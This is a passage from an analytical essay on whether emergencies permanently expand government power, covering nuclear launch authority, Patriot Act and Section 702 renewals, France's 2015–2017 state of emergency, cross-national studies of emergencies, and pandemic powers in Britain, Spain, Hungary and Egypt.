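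Knight-Boyle sympathises with the reformers but finds problems in each plan. A president fighting a war could claim that his constitutional role as commander in chief entitles him to choose the weapons. Officials might disagree about whether an attack was imminent. A second person with a veto might be dead or unreachable, and a defence secretary whom the president appointed and can dismiss is a doubtful check on him. These objections are strongest when missiles are already in the air and much weaker for a first strike in peacetime, when there is time to seek approval. The Markey and Lieu bill is aimed at first strikes.

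At present the main check is that officers must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former commander of the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle he could not imagine senior officers simply obeying one. Missile crews, though, would know almost nothing about why an order had come, and they presume that orders are lawful. Greg Weaver, another expert she interviewed, worries less about a president who suddenly goes mad than about one who is erratic during a war, when far more strikes could be legal.

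### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency?

Wills argues that the bomb changed the whole presidency. Earlier American wars suspended parts of the Constitution temporarily, but after 1945 the Cold War began before the wartime emergency had ended. The Manhattan Project's success seemed to justify its methods, including secret funding, surveillance and concentrated authority. Wills thinks these methods spread to decisions unrelated to nuclear weapons. In his telling, Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised Truman not to ask Congress to approve the Korean War, even though it would have agreed, because asking would weaken the president's authority to act instantly.

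In Wills's account, new presidents change little because officials tell them that the secret apparatus took years to build, that they will probably need it, and that its staff may reveal secrets if they dismantle it. Higgs makes a similar point about agencies defending themselves, but here secrecy protects the agencies too. Wills recalls that before the Gulf War of 1991, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs urged Congress to give sanctions more time. The next day the secretary of state dismissed the retired chairman's opinion because he could no longer read the classified cables.

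Reviewers were divided on Wills's book. *Arming the president* (Westbrook, 2010) called it a dud. Coffey (2011) complained that Wills makes one thing explain everything, and quoted Alexander Hamilton's remark that war by its nature strengthens the executive against the legislature. Roosevelt's use of emergency economic powers to close the banks in 1933, twelve years before the bomb, supports Coffey. Wills counts Truman's seizure of the steel mills as a product of the new emergency, but the seizure failed, so the bomb may have encouraged presidents to claim more power without guaranteeing that they would get it.

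Another explanation is that the weapon's danger, rather than the war, required central control. This explains government ownership of fissile material well. Groves and the scientists who opposed him all wanted a government monopoly, and the Baruch Plan would have centralised control even further. A country that discovered the bomb in peacetime would probably have imposed a monopoly too. The explanation also fits later events, since Congress loosened control over power stations, where the danger was smaller, but kept it over bombs.

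The danger of nuclear weapons does not explain why one person should decide whether to use them. "President and the Bomb" contrasts the American system with the Soviet Union's, in which a committee, the Politburo, could delegate the power to the military. The United States chose the president because Truman distrusted his generals. In August 1945 no other country had a bomb, so there was nothing to respond to quickly, and Wills is wrong that the original reason was speed. But this correction strengthens his larger point, because the president kept the power after the first reason faded and a new one replaced it. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, argued that the end of the Cold War made room for a more deliberative system, but no president or Congress has built one since then.

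### A power with no previous owner

After the First World War the government returned the railways to the companies that had owned them. It could not do the same with the bomb, because the Second World War had created both the technology and the government's control over it. No private firm had ever owned the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State, so no company was asking for them back. To let businesses take part, Congress had to create a class of private owners, and it took eight years to begin.

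The ratchet is hard to measure for atomic energy because there was no atomic industry in 1939, so any control the government kept counts as a gain since then. A better baseline is what the government would have controlled if scientists had developed the bomb without a war, which would probably have included the weapons and the fissile material. By that standard, the clearest excess in 1946 was the ban on private nuclear power, which Congress has since reversed. The strongest candidate for a lasting ratchet is the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, but that power came mostly from the generals, since Congress had never chosen which bombs the army dropped.

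Before the government took control of atomic energy, physicists came closest to controlling it. They had discussed splitting the uranium atom at an open conference in Washington in January 1939, and the 1946 act took away their freedom to publish much of what followed. In 1979 the Energy Department used the restricted data rule to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources. A judge granted a temporary injunction, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court has ruled on whether the government can make a private citizen's own deductions secret, and the rule is still in the statute.

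## Counter-terrorism powers in the United States and France after 2001

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Act no expiry date, but it put one on sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed six weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislators had to keep voting to renew the most disputed provisions, and in 2020 they failed to renew them. By contrast, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, France's parliament extended a state of emergency six times, then wrote milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law.

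### Nine extensions of the Patriot Act

The Patriot Act's surveillance provisions mostly loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires the government to get orders from a secret court before it wiretaps suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. Section 215 let the FBI demand "any tangible thing" instead of only a few kinds of business record. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that Section 215 also lowered the standard for getting an order, so the FBI no longer had to show specific facts linking the records to a foreign agent. In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" provision, also temporary, for foreign suspects with no known link to any group.

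| Extended in | New expiry date | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | – |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | – |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | Part of a defence spending law |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | – |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | – |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | – |
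| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | Congress banned bulk collection |
| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Part of a stopgap funding law |

Congress extended Sections 206 and 215 of the Patriot Act nine times. If each vote had been independent, with a 90 percent chance of renewal, the powers would more likely than not have lapsed by the seventh vote. But the votes were far from independent, since largely the same members voted each time with the same fear of being blamed for an attack. Six of the nine extensions also lasted a year or less, which let Congress postpone the debate.

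The March 2006 renewal made more of the USA PATRIOT Act permanent than all the other renewals combined. Many of the 14 provisions it made permanent were uncontroversial, such as those that let criminal investigators share information with intelligence officers. Congress kept expiry dates on the powers its members disagreed about most.

### The secret reading of section 215

In the same renewal, Congress tried to tighten section 215 by requiring that the records be relevant to an investigation. Two months later the government secretly persuaded the FISA court that Americans' phone records met this test in bulk. Companies had to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily lists of which numbers had called which, when and for how long, but not what was said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts could find those calls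 only by searching the whole collection. The NSA had been collecting such records since October 2001 on the president's authority alone.

Congress therefore extended section 215 three times in 2010 and 2011 while most voters and some members did not know how officials were using it. The government had prepared a classified briefing paper for legislators, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators reconsider a power in light of how officials have used it, which members without that information could not do.

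Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the program in June 2013. In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded that the program had no valid legal basis, according to the law firm Hunton. In a passage reproduced by Techdirt, the board noted that Congress had barred the FBI from using section 215 for "threat assessments", early inquiries that need no factual basis. Collecting everyone's records in advance undercut that limit. The board also found "no instance" in which the program had directly helped to discover an unknown terrorist plot. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented from the report, according to the library blog Free Government Information.

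A federal appeals court ruled against bulk collection in May 2015. The government had argued that Congress approved its reading of section 215 by renewing the section, but the judges held that legislators cannot approve an interpretation kept secret from many of them. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and about a day later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular suspect. This narrower program cost about $100 million and produced one significant investigation. It ended in 2019, after the companies had sent the NSA records it had no right to receive.

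In March 2020 both houses wanted to renew what remained of section 215 but disagreed on the bill. Donald Trump, angry that the FBI had used FISA to watch a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up. The three powers therefore expired under the sunset clause, although Congress had not voted to end them.

The three provisions still apply to investigations that began before they expired (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the FBI's inquiries into groups such as al-Qaeda can run for decades.

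### Section 702 after its repeal date

The NSA had also been listening to some international calls without court orders since October 2001. After *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, Congress legalised a version of this surveillance, first for six months in 2007 and then through section 702 of FISA in 2008. Section 702 lets the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The FISA court approves the general procedures once a year rather than approving each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

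The government also collects messages that Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search that collection for a particular American's messages without a warrant. In *Hasbajrami*, a federal district court became the first to hold that such searches generally require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the ruling, which is on appeal.

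Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop, and supporters and critics disagree about their effect. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The number had already roughly halved in 2023, so the 2024 law does not explain the whole drop. Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress, argued that the true figure may be much higher because the FBI did not track every search. The 2024 law wrote limits on searches into statute, but it also extended the reach of collection. Goitein objected that it let the government demand help from a far wider range of companies.

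In April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year renewal of Section 702 and the 18-month renewal Trump had demanded, and Congress passed a ten-day extension, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House passed a second short extension by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Section 702 expired on 12 June.

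Collection continued after the repeal because the FISA court had approved new procedures on 17 March, and the law keeps such an approval valid until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center calculates that the surveillance can therefore run until March 2027. The FISA court had accepted a similar arrangement in 2008, when the six-month law ran out. Once the current approval expires, the government would have to seek a court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Six days before the repeal, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap, which would replace the expired law with the kind of presidential authority the NSA had relied on in 2001.

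The expiry date has still given critics leverage, because supporters of section 702 need votes from people who want a warrant rule. If the section were permanent, they could have ignored that demand. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew section 702 before his party takes over because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a Republican senator's plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence policy bill.

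### The war authorization and the emergency of 2001

Two other measures from September 2001 have lasted without Congress voting to keep them. On 14 September Congress authorised the president to use force against those he determined had planned or aided the attacks, and against anyone who harboured them. Only one member, Barbara Lee, voted no. The law had no expiry date, and presidents of both parties soon read it to cover "associated forces". By 2021 they had cited it for operations in at least 22 countries (Bomboy 2026, *Looking Back*).

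The authorization matters because a 1973 law requires a president to end unauthorized hostilities within 60 days. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) cites it as authority for detentions at Guantánamo Bay, operations in Iraq and Syria, and strikes in Nigeria on 25 December 2025 against the Islamic State, which took its present form long after 2001.

The Supreme Court narrowed the detention power that presidents drew from the authorization but did not limit their power to use military force under it. In 2004 it held that an American citizen detained as an enemy fighter must be able to contest the grounds before a neutral decision-maker. In 2006 it struck down the military tribunals George W. Bush had set up, and in 2008 it let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo challenge their detention in ordinary courts.

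In December 2025, Congress repealed the separate authorizations for the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, many years after both had lost their purpose. A bill to repeal the 2001 law, introduced the same month, has not progressed. Repealing it might also change less than it once would have, because the White House relied only on the president's constitutional powers for the 2025 strikes on Iran, Yemen and alleged drug boats.

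Presidents have renewed the national emergency that Bush declared on 14 September 2001 every year since. Trump's renewal in September 2026 was the 25th in a row, Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Trump's reason was that "the terrorist threat continues", the same phrase he used a year earlier in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (Federal Register, 2025).

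### France under emergency law, 2015–2017

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that France had written for the Algerian War and kept as a standby power. The law let the interior minister and the prefects, who represent the state in each region, order house searches and house arrests without a judge's approval. Parliament must pass a law to extend such an emergency beyond twelve days.

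| Extension law | Emergency extended to | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | Wider grounds for house arrest; no more press censorship |
| February 2016 | May 2016 | – |
| May 2016 | July 2016 | No house searches |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | Searches restored after the Nice attack |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | A twelve-month limit on most house arrests |
| July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a replacement law |

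The first extension passed the National Assembly by 551 votes to 6. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that he would let the state of emergency expire. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Hollande reversed his decision within hours. Emergency powers had been in force for eight months and had not prevented the attack, but few politicians wanted to drop them after it.

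Police carried out nearly 4,500 searches under France's state of emergency, more than 3,000 of them in the first three months, and the interior ministry put about 440 people under house arrest. A National Assembly oversight report of December 2016 found that some 4,300 searches had led to 61 terrorism-related proceedings. Twenty of these were for terrorist conspiracy, roughly one for every 200 searches, and most of the rest concerned statements glorifying terrorism. Police also found hundreds of weapons and uncovered many ordinary crimes.

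The interior ministry said the security services foiled 32 attacks during the emergency, but it did not show how many of those successes depended on emergency powers. Some searches may have disrupted plots without leading to charges. Even so, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, had concluded by January 2016 that the measures were losing most of their effect because suspects had learned to expect them, and Parliament went on to extend the emergency five more times.

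Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Within weeks, the interior ministry put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest during a United Nations summit in Paris. The highest administrative court allowed this, accepting that protests would distract police from the terrorist threat. Amnesty International, in *A Right Not a Threat* (2017), counted 639 orders banning individuals from demonstrations over about eighteen months, of which 574 targeted protests against a labour law.

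### What the law of October 2017 kept

After his election in May 2017, Emmanuel Macron promised to end the emergency, and his government prepared a law to replace it. Parliament passed the law that October, two weeks before the emergency expired.

| Emergency power | Version in ordinary law |
|---|---|
| House searches on a prefect's order | A judge must approve each search, and only to prevent terrorism |
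| House arrest for up to 12 hours a day, with up to three police check-ins | The interior minister can confine a suspect to an area no smaller than a town and require one check-in a day, for at most 12 months |
| Closing places of worship and meeting places | Prefects can close places of worship for up to six months if preaching there incites terrorism |
| Security zones | Prefects can set up guarded perimeters around events at risk |
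| Curfews and bans on individuals joining protests | None |

The surviving powers were narrower than before, and officials at first used them sparingly. In the first year they issued about 70 control orders, the successor to house arrest, and searched a handful of homes. But the government could now do both without a state of emergency. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the United Nations expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, warned after a visit in 2018 that the law had created a "de facto state of qualified emergency".

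Parliament first set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them to 31 July 2021. The day before that deadline, a new law made them permanent. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, blocked one expansion that would have doubled the maximum length of control orders for people released after terrorism sentences. In 2019, it had also struck down an attempt to give prefects a general power to ban individuals from protests. Control orders became much more common in 2024, when the interior ministry issued several hundred around the Paris Olympics.

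### Renewal and absorption compared

A temporary power that is repeatedly renewed keeps its full strength, but it ends if legislators stop renewing it. French police could search homes without a judge's approval only while parliament kept extending the state of emergency, and section 215 of the Patriot Act could lapse if Congress failed to agree on renewing it. Absorbing a power into ordinary law weakens it but removes the need for renewal. A French government can now issue a control order without persuading parliament that the country is in danger.

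Congress and the French Parliament both used expiry dates as trial periods, after which they usually made the powers permanent. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act and four of the French law of 2017 began with sunset clauses, and eighteen of these twenty became permanent. The other two lapsed after eighteen years. Most of the rest of the Patriot Act had no expiry date.

The record does not prove that expiry dates end bad powers, because legislators kept those dates on the powers they distrusted, which were more likely to lapse anyway. Still, the 2001 war authorization has no expiry date and remains in force, although it is at least as contested as section 215 was and members of Congress have been trying to repeal it for years.

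### Do emergency rules seep into normal law?

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that emergency law depends on a separation between emergency and normal life that does not last in practice. He argued that people get used to exceptional measures, that each crisis starts from the powers left by the last, and that measures aimed at one group or region spread to others. His examples include a 1988 rule that let courts in Northern Ireland draw conclusions from a suspect's silence. Britain introduced the rule supposedly because of terrorism, then extended it to England and Wales in 1994.

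In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply that ratchet theorists have never explained why change should run in only one direction. If inertia protects an emergency law after a crisis, it should also have protected the ordinary law that existed before the crisis. If frightened voters can get a power enacted, calmer voters should be able to get it repealed. Posner and Vermeule also point out that American governments ended the internments and press prosecutions of earlier wars. Where a measure does last, it may be because the government learned something useful.

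Mark Tushnet's *Defending Korematsu?* (2003) takes its title from the 1944 Supreme Court decision that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Tushnet thinks societies later recognise such measures as exaggerated and do not repeat them, but can still make new mistakes because each new threat looks different from the last.

Gross's account fits France best. The law of 2017 moved emergency powers into ordinary law almost item by item, and the bans on protesters show that use of the powers spread from terrorists to trade unionists during the emergency. The account fits the Patriot Act less well, because section 215 reverted to its pre-2001 wording for new investigations. For the same reason, Michael McConnell's claim in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power has "only expanded" since 2001 is too strong, though it describes war powers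 fairly.

The reversals support Posner and Vermeule, and so does the pattern of which powers ended. Bulk phone collection, which had found no unknown plot, ended, while section 702, which even many critics consider valuable, has far more defenders. But French control orders became permanent without comparable evidence that they work, and the American and French records together provide the ratchet mechanism that Posner and Vermeule could not find. Inertia slows both expansion and repeal, but a crisis suspends it only for expansion. Fear makes a law unusually easy to pass, as the votes of 2001 and 2015 show, while repeal later has to go through the ordinary process. A politician who ends a power before an attack will also be blamed for it, as Hollande saw in July 2016, while one who keeps an unnecessary power seldom faces blame.

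This mechanism depends on who has to win a vote, and a sunset clause changes that by making supporters of a power win one to keep it. The ratchet is weaker than the one Gross describes when legislators can set an expiry date, though they set one for only two of the twenty provisions.

Both countries show the kind of learning from past emergencies that Tushnet describes. France's first law extending its state of emergency, passed a week after the November 2015 attacks, removed the old power to censor the press, and the United States did not repeat the mass internment of the 1940s. But Tushnet's argument depends on the public finding out what the government did, and Congress banned bulk collection of phone records only after a contractor broke the law to reveal it.

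The same problem affects Gross's proposed remedy. He wanted officials who face a true emergency to act outside the law if they must, admit it openly, and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse them. Keeping the exception illegal would stop it from gradually becoming part of ordinary law. In the NSA's wiretapping after October 2001, officials acted outside the law but did not admit it. When the public found out, Congress protected the phone companies from lawsuits and wrote the practice into law as section 702.

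## States of emergency and pandemic powers across countries

The United States and France have strong courts and long experience of democracy, so they are poor guides to how emergencies usually end. Researchers have therefore compared dozens of countries. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, recorded the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012, and other datasets track when governments declared emergencies. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016.

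### Sixty democracies under emergency rule

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a country was 59% more likely to become less democratic while a state of emergency was in force. Their published article, *Autocratization by Decree*, raises the figure to 75%. Both versions cover the same number of countries over the same years, so the difference probably comes from changes in method, and neither figure is very precise.

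A 75% increase is more alarming if democracies often decline in ordinary years. If democracy weakened in 4 of every 100 ordinary years, to take an invented example, it would weaken in 7 of every 100 emergency years.

The main difficulty is that leaders who want to weaken democracy have more reason to declare emergencies. In a hypothetical 10,000 years of democratic government, such leaders hold power for 1,000. Democracy declines in 10% of their years and in 2% of other leaders' years, whether or not there is an emergency. Leaders who want to weaken democracy declare emergencies in 40% of their years, and other leaders do so in 10%.

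| | Years | Years in which democracy declines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an emergency | 1,300 | 58 | 4.5% |
| No emergency | 8,700 | 222 | 2.6% |

In this example, decline is about 75% more likely under an emergency, even though emergencies have no effect on it. Showing that the declaration came before the decline doesn't establish that it caused the decline, because the leader's intentions came before both.

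Lührmann and Rooney accept part of this objection. Their 2019 title compares states of emergency to a fever, which is both a symptom of a sick democracy and something that may make it worse. In the published article, they claim only that emergencies "might inspire" decline.

Lührmann and Rooney's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* warned Americans by pointing to Turkey, which international observers no longer consider democratic. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had wanted a stronger presidency for years. After a failed coup in July 2016, his government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and in April 2017, with the emergency still in force, it won a referendum that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. Without the emergency, Erdoğan would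 have found it much harder to purge the civil service.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* also found a clear link between emergencies and democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Five countries with well-known emergencies are a poor sample, just as famous powers are a poor guide to the ratchet. South Korea is also the exception among them, because legislators voted down martial law within hours of President Yoon Suk Yeol declaring it late on 3 December 2024. The constitution there requires a president to lift martial law when a majority of all legislators demands it. American legislators had a similar power over emergencies until the *Chadha* ruling of 1983.

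### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

Leaders cannot cause earthquakes, so natural disasters offer a way around the problem of intent. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt, the economists who found emergency clauses in nine out of ten constitutions, studied up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They included a country in a given year only if a disaster had affected at least one in a thousand of its citizens.

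They scored each constitution in two ways. One score covers how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must agree, and which events justify it. The other covers what the government gains by declaring it, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, seize property or censor the media. Each score runs from 0 to 1. Simplified, their equation is:

log(deaths) = a + b × log(people affected) + c × (powers gained) + other factors

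The number of people affected controls for the severity of the disaster. The other factors include income, population, region, form of government and the previous year's death toll. If emergency powers help governments save lives, c should be negative. If c were, hypothetically, 0.5, a country with the highest score would have about 65% more deaths than one with the lowest score in an equally severe disaster.

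Deaths were clearly higher where the constitution gave the government more powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall. Repression also increased more after severe disasters where governments stood to gain more powers.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their example is Rafael Trujillo, who responded to a hurricane in the Dominican Republic by imposing martial law and "emergency taxes" and went on to rule for three decades.

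The economists found that the link between written powers and deaths was just as strong whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which fits this explanation badly. A leader who uses an earthquake as a pretext would normally declare an emergency first, since the declaration unlocks the powers. If powers that nobody invoked are associated with extra deaths, the constitution may be a sign of something else, such as a badly run state or a government that fears no opposition. They control for income and type of government, but neither measures competence directly. They also warn that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, so the result does not rule out the pretext explanation.

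The measure of severity is also a problem. If a government evacuates a coast before a storm, fewer people are affected, and the equation treats the storm as less severe instead of attributing the reduction to the government. Emergency powers could therefore save lives in this way without the effect appearing in c.

Lührmann and Rooney examined declared emergencies, but some governments may have declared them as a pretext. The disaster study excludes invented crises but cannot show that the emergencies caused the harm. Older research on repression is also inconclusive. *Emergencies* cites one study that found less repression by governments with emergency clauses in their constitutions, and another that found more abuse where such clauses were tighter.

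### What governments did with pandemic powers

Covid-19 came closer to a natural experiment, because it reached almost every country within a few months and no government had planned it. In the first wave, 99 governments declared states of emergency.

Some governments abused their powers at once. Mauritius, Thailand and Serbia suspended their legislatures, and Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended courts. In Angola, police enforcing the lockdown killed at least seven people, most of them children, according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In the first months of the pandemic, V-Dem, an institute in Gothenburg that rates the world's democracies, forecast in *Pandemic Backsliding* that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline, but it did not measure whether they declined. Later, *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle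 and colleagues, 2021) compared governments' violations of democratic standards with death rates and found no sign that the violations had saved lives.

Many governments gave the powers back. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, after only a few days of debate. Its powers included letting officials detain people who might be infectious. Most of its temporary powers were to end after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Members could only accept or reject the whole package, and they accepted it by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. The remaining temporary powers lapsed on schedule in March 2022.

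The expiry mattered less than it seemed to, because ministers had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date. A future health secretary can use it again. Parliament also made some of the temporary rules permanent, including rules on video court hearings, though few people would call those a concentration of power.

In Spain the courts did more than the legislature to limit emergency powers. The lower house approved a single six-month extension of the second national state of alarm, which ended in May 2021. That October the Constitutional Court ruled the extension unconstitutional, partly because legislators had given up their chance to review the measures during those six months. The ruling came too late to affect that emergency, but it will make a long blanket extension harder in future.

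Researchers have counted declarations far more carefully than endings, so it is hard to say how many of the 99 governments gave up all their emergency powers. The evidence is clearer for Europe, where *Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) identifies Hungary as the only country apart from Ukraine to have kept some form of emergency in place for more than five years after the pandemic began. Formal emergencies therefore ended nearly everywhere in Europe, though some of the powers may remain in ordinary law.

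### Hungary's emergency changes its reason

Hungary's "state of danger" let the government override acts of Parliament by decree. In 2020 the minister Gergely Gulyás promised that it would "end sooner than in most European countries".

| Period | Reason for the emergency |
|---|---|
| March–June 2020 | Covid-19 |
| November 2020–May 2022 | Covid-19 |
| May 2022–May 2026 | The war in Ukraine |
| Since March 2016, as a separate emergency | Mass migration |

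By early 2022 Hungary's government had lifted most pandemic restrictions, but it kept the emergency and used it to issue decrees about the war in Ukraine. The constitution did not yet allow an emergency over a war in another country. On 24 May 2022 Parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party and its ally held two-thirds of the seats, amended the constitution to allow one. The new emergency began the next day and overlapped with the pandemic one for a week.

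From November 2022 the Hungarian government needed Parliament's approval to extend the emergency beyond 30 days. According to Telex's *State of danger can now be extended by up to 180 days* (2022), Parliament could grant up to 180 days at a time, as often as it liked. On paper this resembled the French system. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group quoted in eucrim's *Hungary* (2026), pointed out that the rule doesn't restrain a government with a safe two-thirds majority, which has little risk of losing the vote.

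Horváth counted 3,160 government decrees between March 2020 and the end of 2024, and about a third of them, 1,081, were emergency decrees. The emergency decrees overrode more than 200 laws for varying periods. More than a hundred of them had no visible connection with either the pandemic or the war, though most had at least some link to a crisis. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) lists several of the more unusual ones, including a ban on banks removing cash machines and a decree giving the justice minister full access to the files of a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre.

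Judges did little to stop this. In 2025 the Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency measures. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other fifteen because the government had already repealed the challenged rules. On 6 May 2026, three days before a new Parliament met, the Court did annul part of a decree that had ordered judges to drop pending cases about a tax on local councils.

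After Orbán lost the 2026 election to Péter Magyar, Magyar asked the outgoing government to prolong the emergency until the end of May, because at least 160 emergency decrees would otherwise lapse overnight. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that the government refused. The new Parliament turned many of the decrees into law at its first sitting on 9 May, before the emergency expired on 13 May. These included the subsidised fuel price, a looser version of the limit on shops' profit margins, and a pause on loan repayments for some farmers.

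The old government was partly responsible for this. Orbán's majority had been converting decrees into statutes since at least 2025, and most of the decrees would otherwise have lapsed with the emergency, according to Telex's *They announced the end of the special legal order five years ago* (2025). But Magyar's request shows a form of ratchet that affects even a government's opponents. The longer a country runs on emergency decrees, the more farmers, shops and taxpayers depend on them, and the more disruptive it becomes to end the emergency.

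Still, the state lost some power even though most of the price controls stayed and the range of what it regulates barely changed. The government can no longer make or unmake such rules by decree, and changing them now takes an act of Parliament. Some decrees also lapsed. The new law sets no end date for many of the others, and Deloitte's *Emergency decrees* (2026) advised businesses that these might become permanent or disappear.

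The migration emergency has lasted longer than either of the others. It began in March 2016, and in September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to 31 December. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist. The extension is evidence against blaming Hungary's long emergency entirely on Orbán. The European Commission praised his successor's government in its first months for reforms to restore the rule of law, but that government still renewed the emergency it had inherited.

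### Egypt's decades of renewal

Egypt was under a state of emergency almost continuously from the war of 1967 until May 2012, under a law passed in 1958. The one long gap, of about eighteen months, ended in October 1981, when soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the emergency in force for his whole presidency, and Parliament renewed it every few years. Police could hold people without charge, and the government could send cases to special courts that allowed no ordinary appeal.

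The 2011 uprising that removed Hosni Mubarak made Egypt's state of emergency a political embarrassment, and it expired in 2012. To prevent another permanent emergency, the 2014 constitution limited emergencies to three months with a single renewal. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government declared a national emergency after church bombings in April 2017 and kept it going for more than four years by letting it lapse briefly each time it reached the limit, then declaring a new one.

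Sisi finally ended Egypt's state of emergency in October 2021. Within a week, Parliament had amended the counter-terrorism law so that the president could order curfews and similar measures without declaring one. France also wrote its emergency powers into ordinary law, but in weaker form. Egypt's courts and Parliament resisted far less than France's, so ending the emergency changed little.

### Whether people got used to giving up rights

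Peacock and Wiseman, like Higgs, traced the ratchet largely to habit, and the pandemic let economists test whether people get used to losing rights. For *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries, including China and the United States, between March 2020 and January 2021.

People were willing to give up some rights for better protection from the disease, and more willing when they felt in more danger. Alsan and colleagues found that when people's concern about their health rose by one standard deviation, their willingness to sacrifice rights rose by 68% to 83% of the gap between the average Chinese and the average American citizen. The survey answers also matched behaviour, such as demand for contact-tracing apps, donations and petitions.

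Willingness to give up rights changed as the pandemic went on, but an earlier version of the study (2020) found that its link to perceived risk stayed about the same, so a given fall in fear lowered willingness about as much in the autumn as in the spring. This counts against habit as the cause of a ratchet, because people who had grown used to restrictions would have gone on accepting them as their fear receded. It fits Posner and Vermeule better, since they expect calmer voters to want their rights back. But the surveys ran for less than a year, and Peacock and Wiseman were writing about habits that formed over a whole war.

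In every country, people with less income or education, or from disadvantaged racial groups, were less willing to sacrifice rights than better-off people, a difference that does not show up in the averages. Majority support for emergency powers may therefore come mainly from people who expect the police to leave them alone.

In *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, the same researchers told randomly chosen people in several Western democracies about the strict measures East Asian governments had used against the virus. Those people became less willing to give up their own rights and more worried about losing them in the long run.

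### El Salvador's popular emergency

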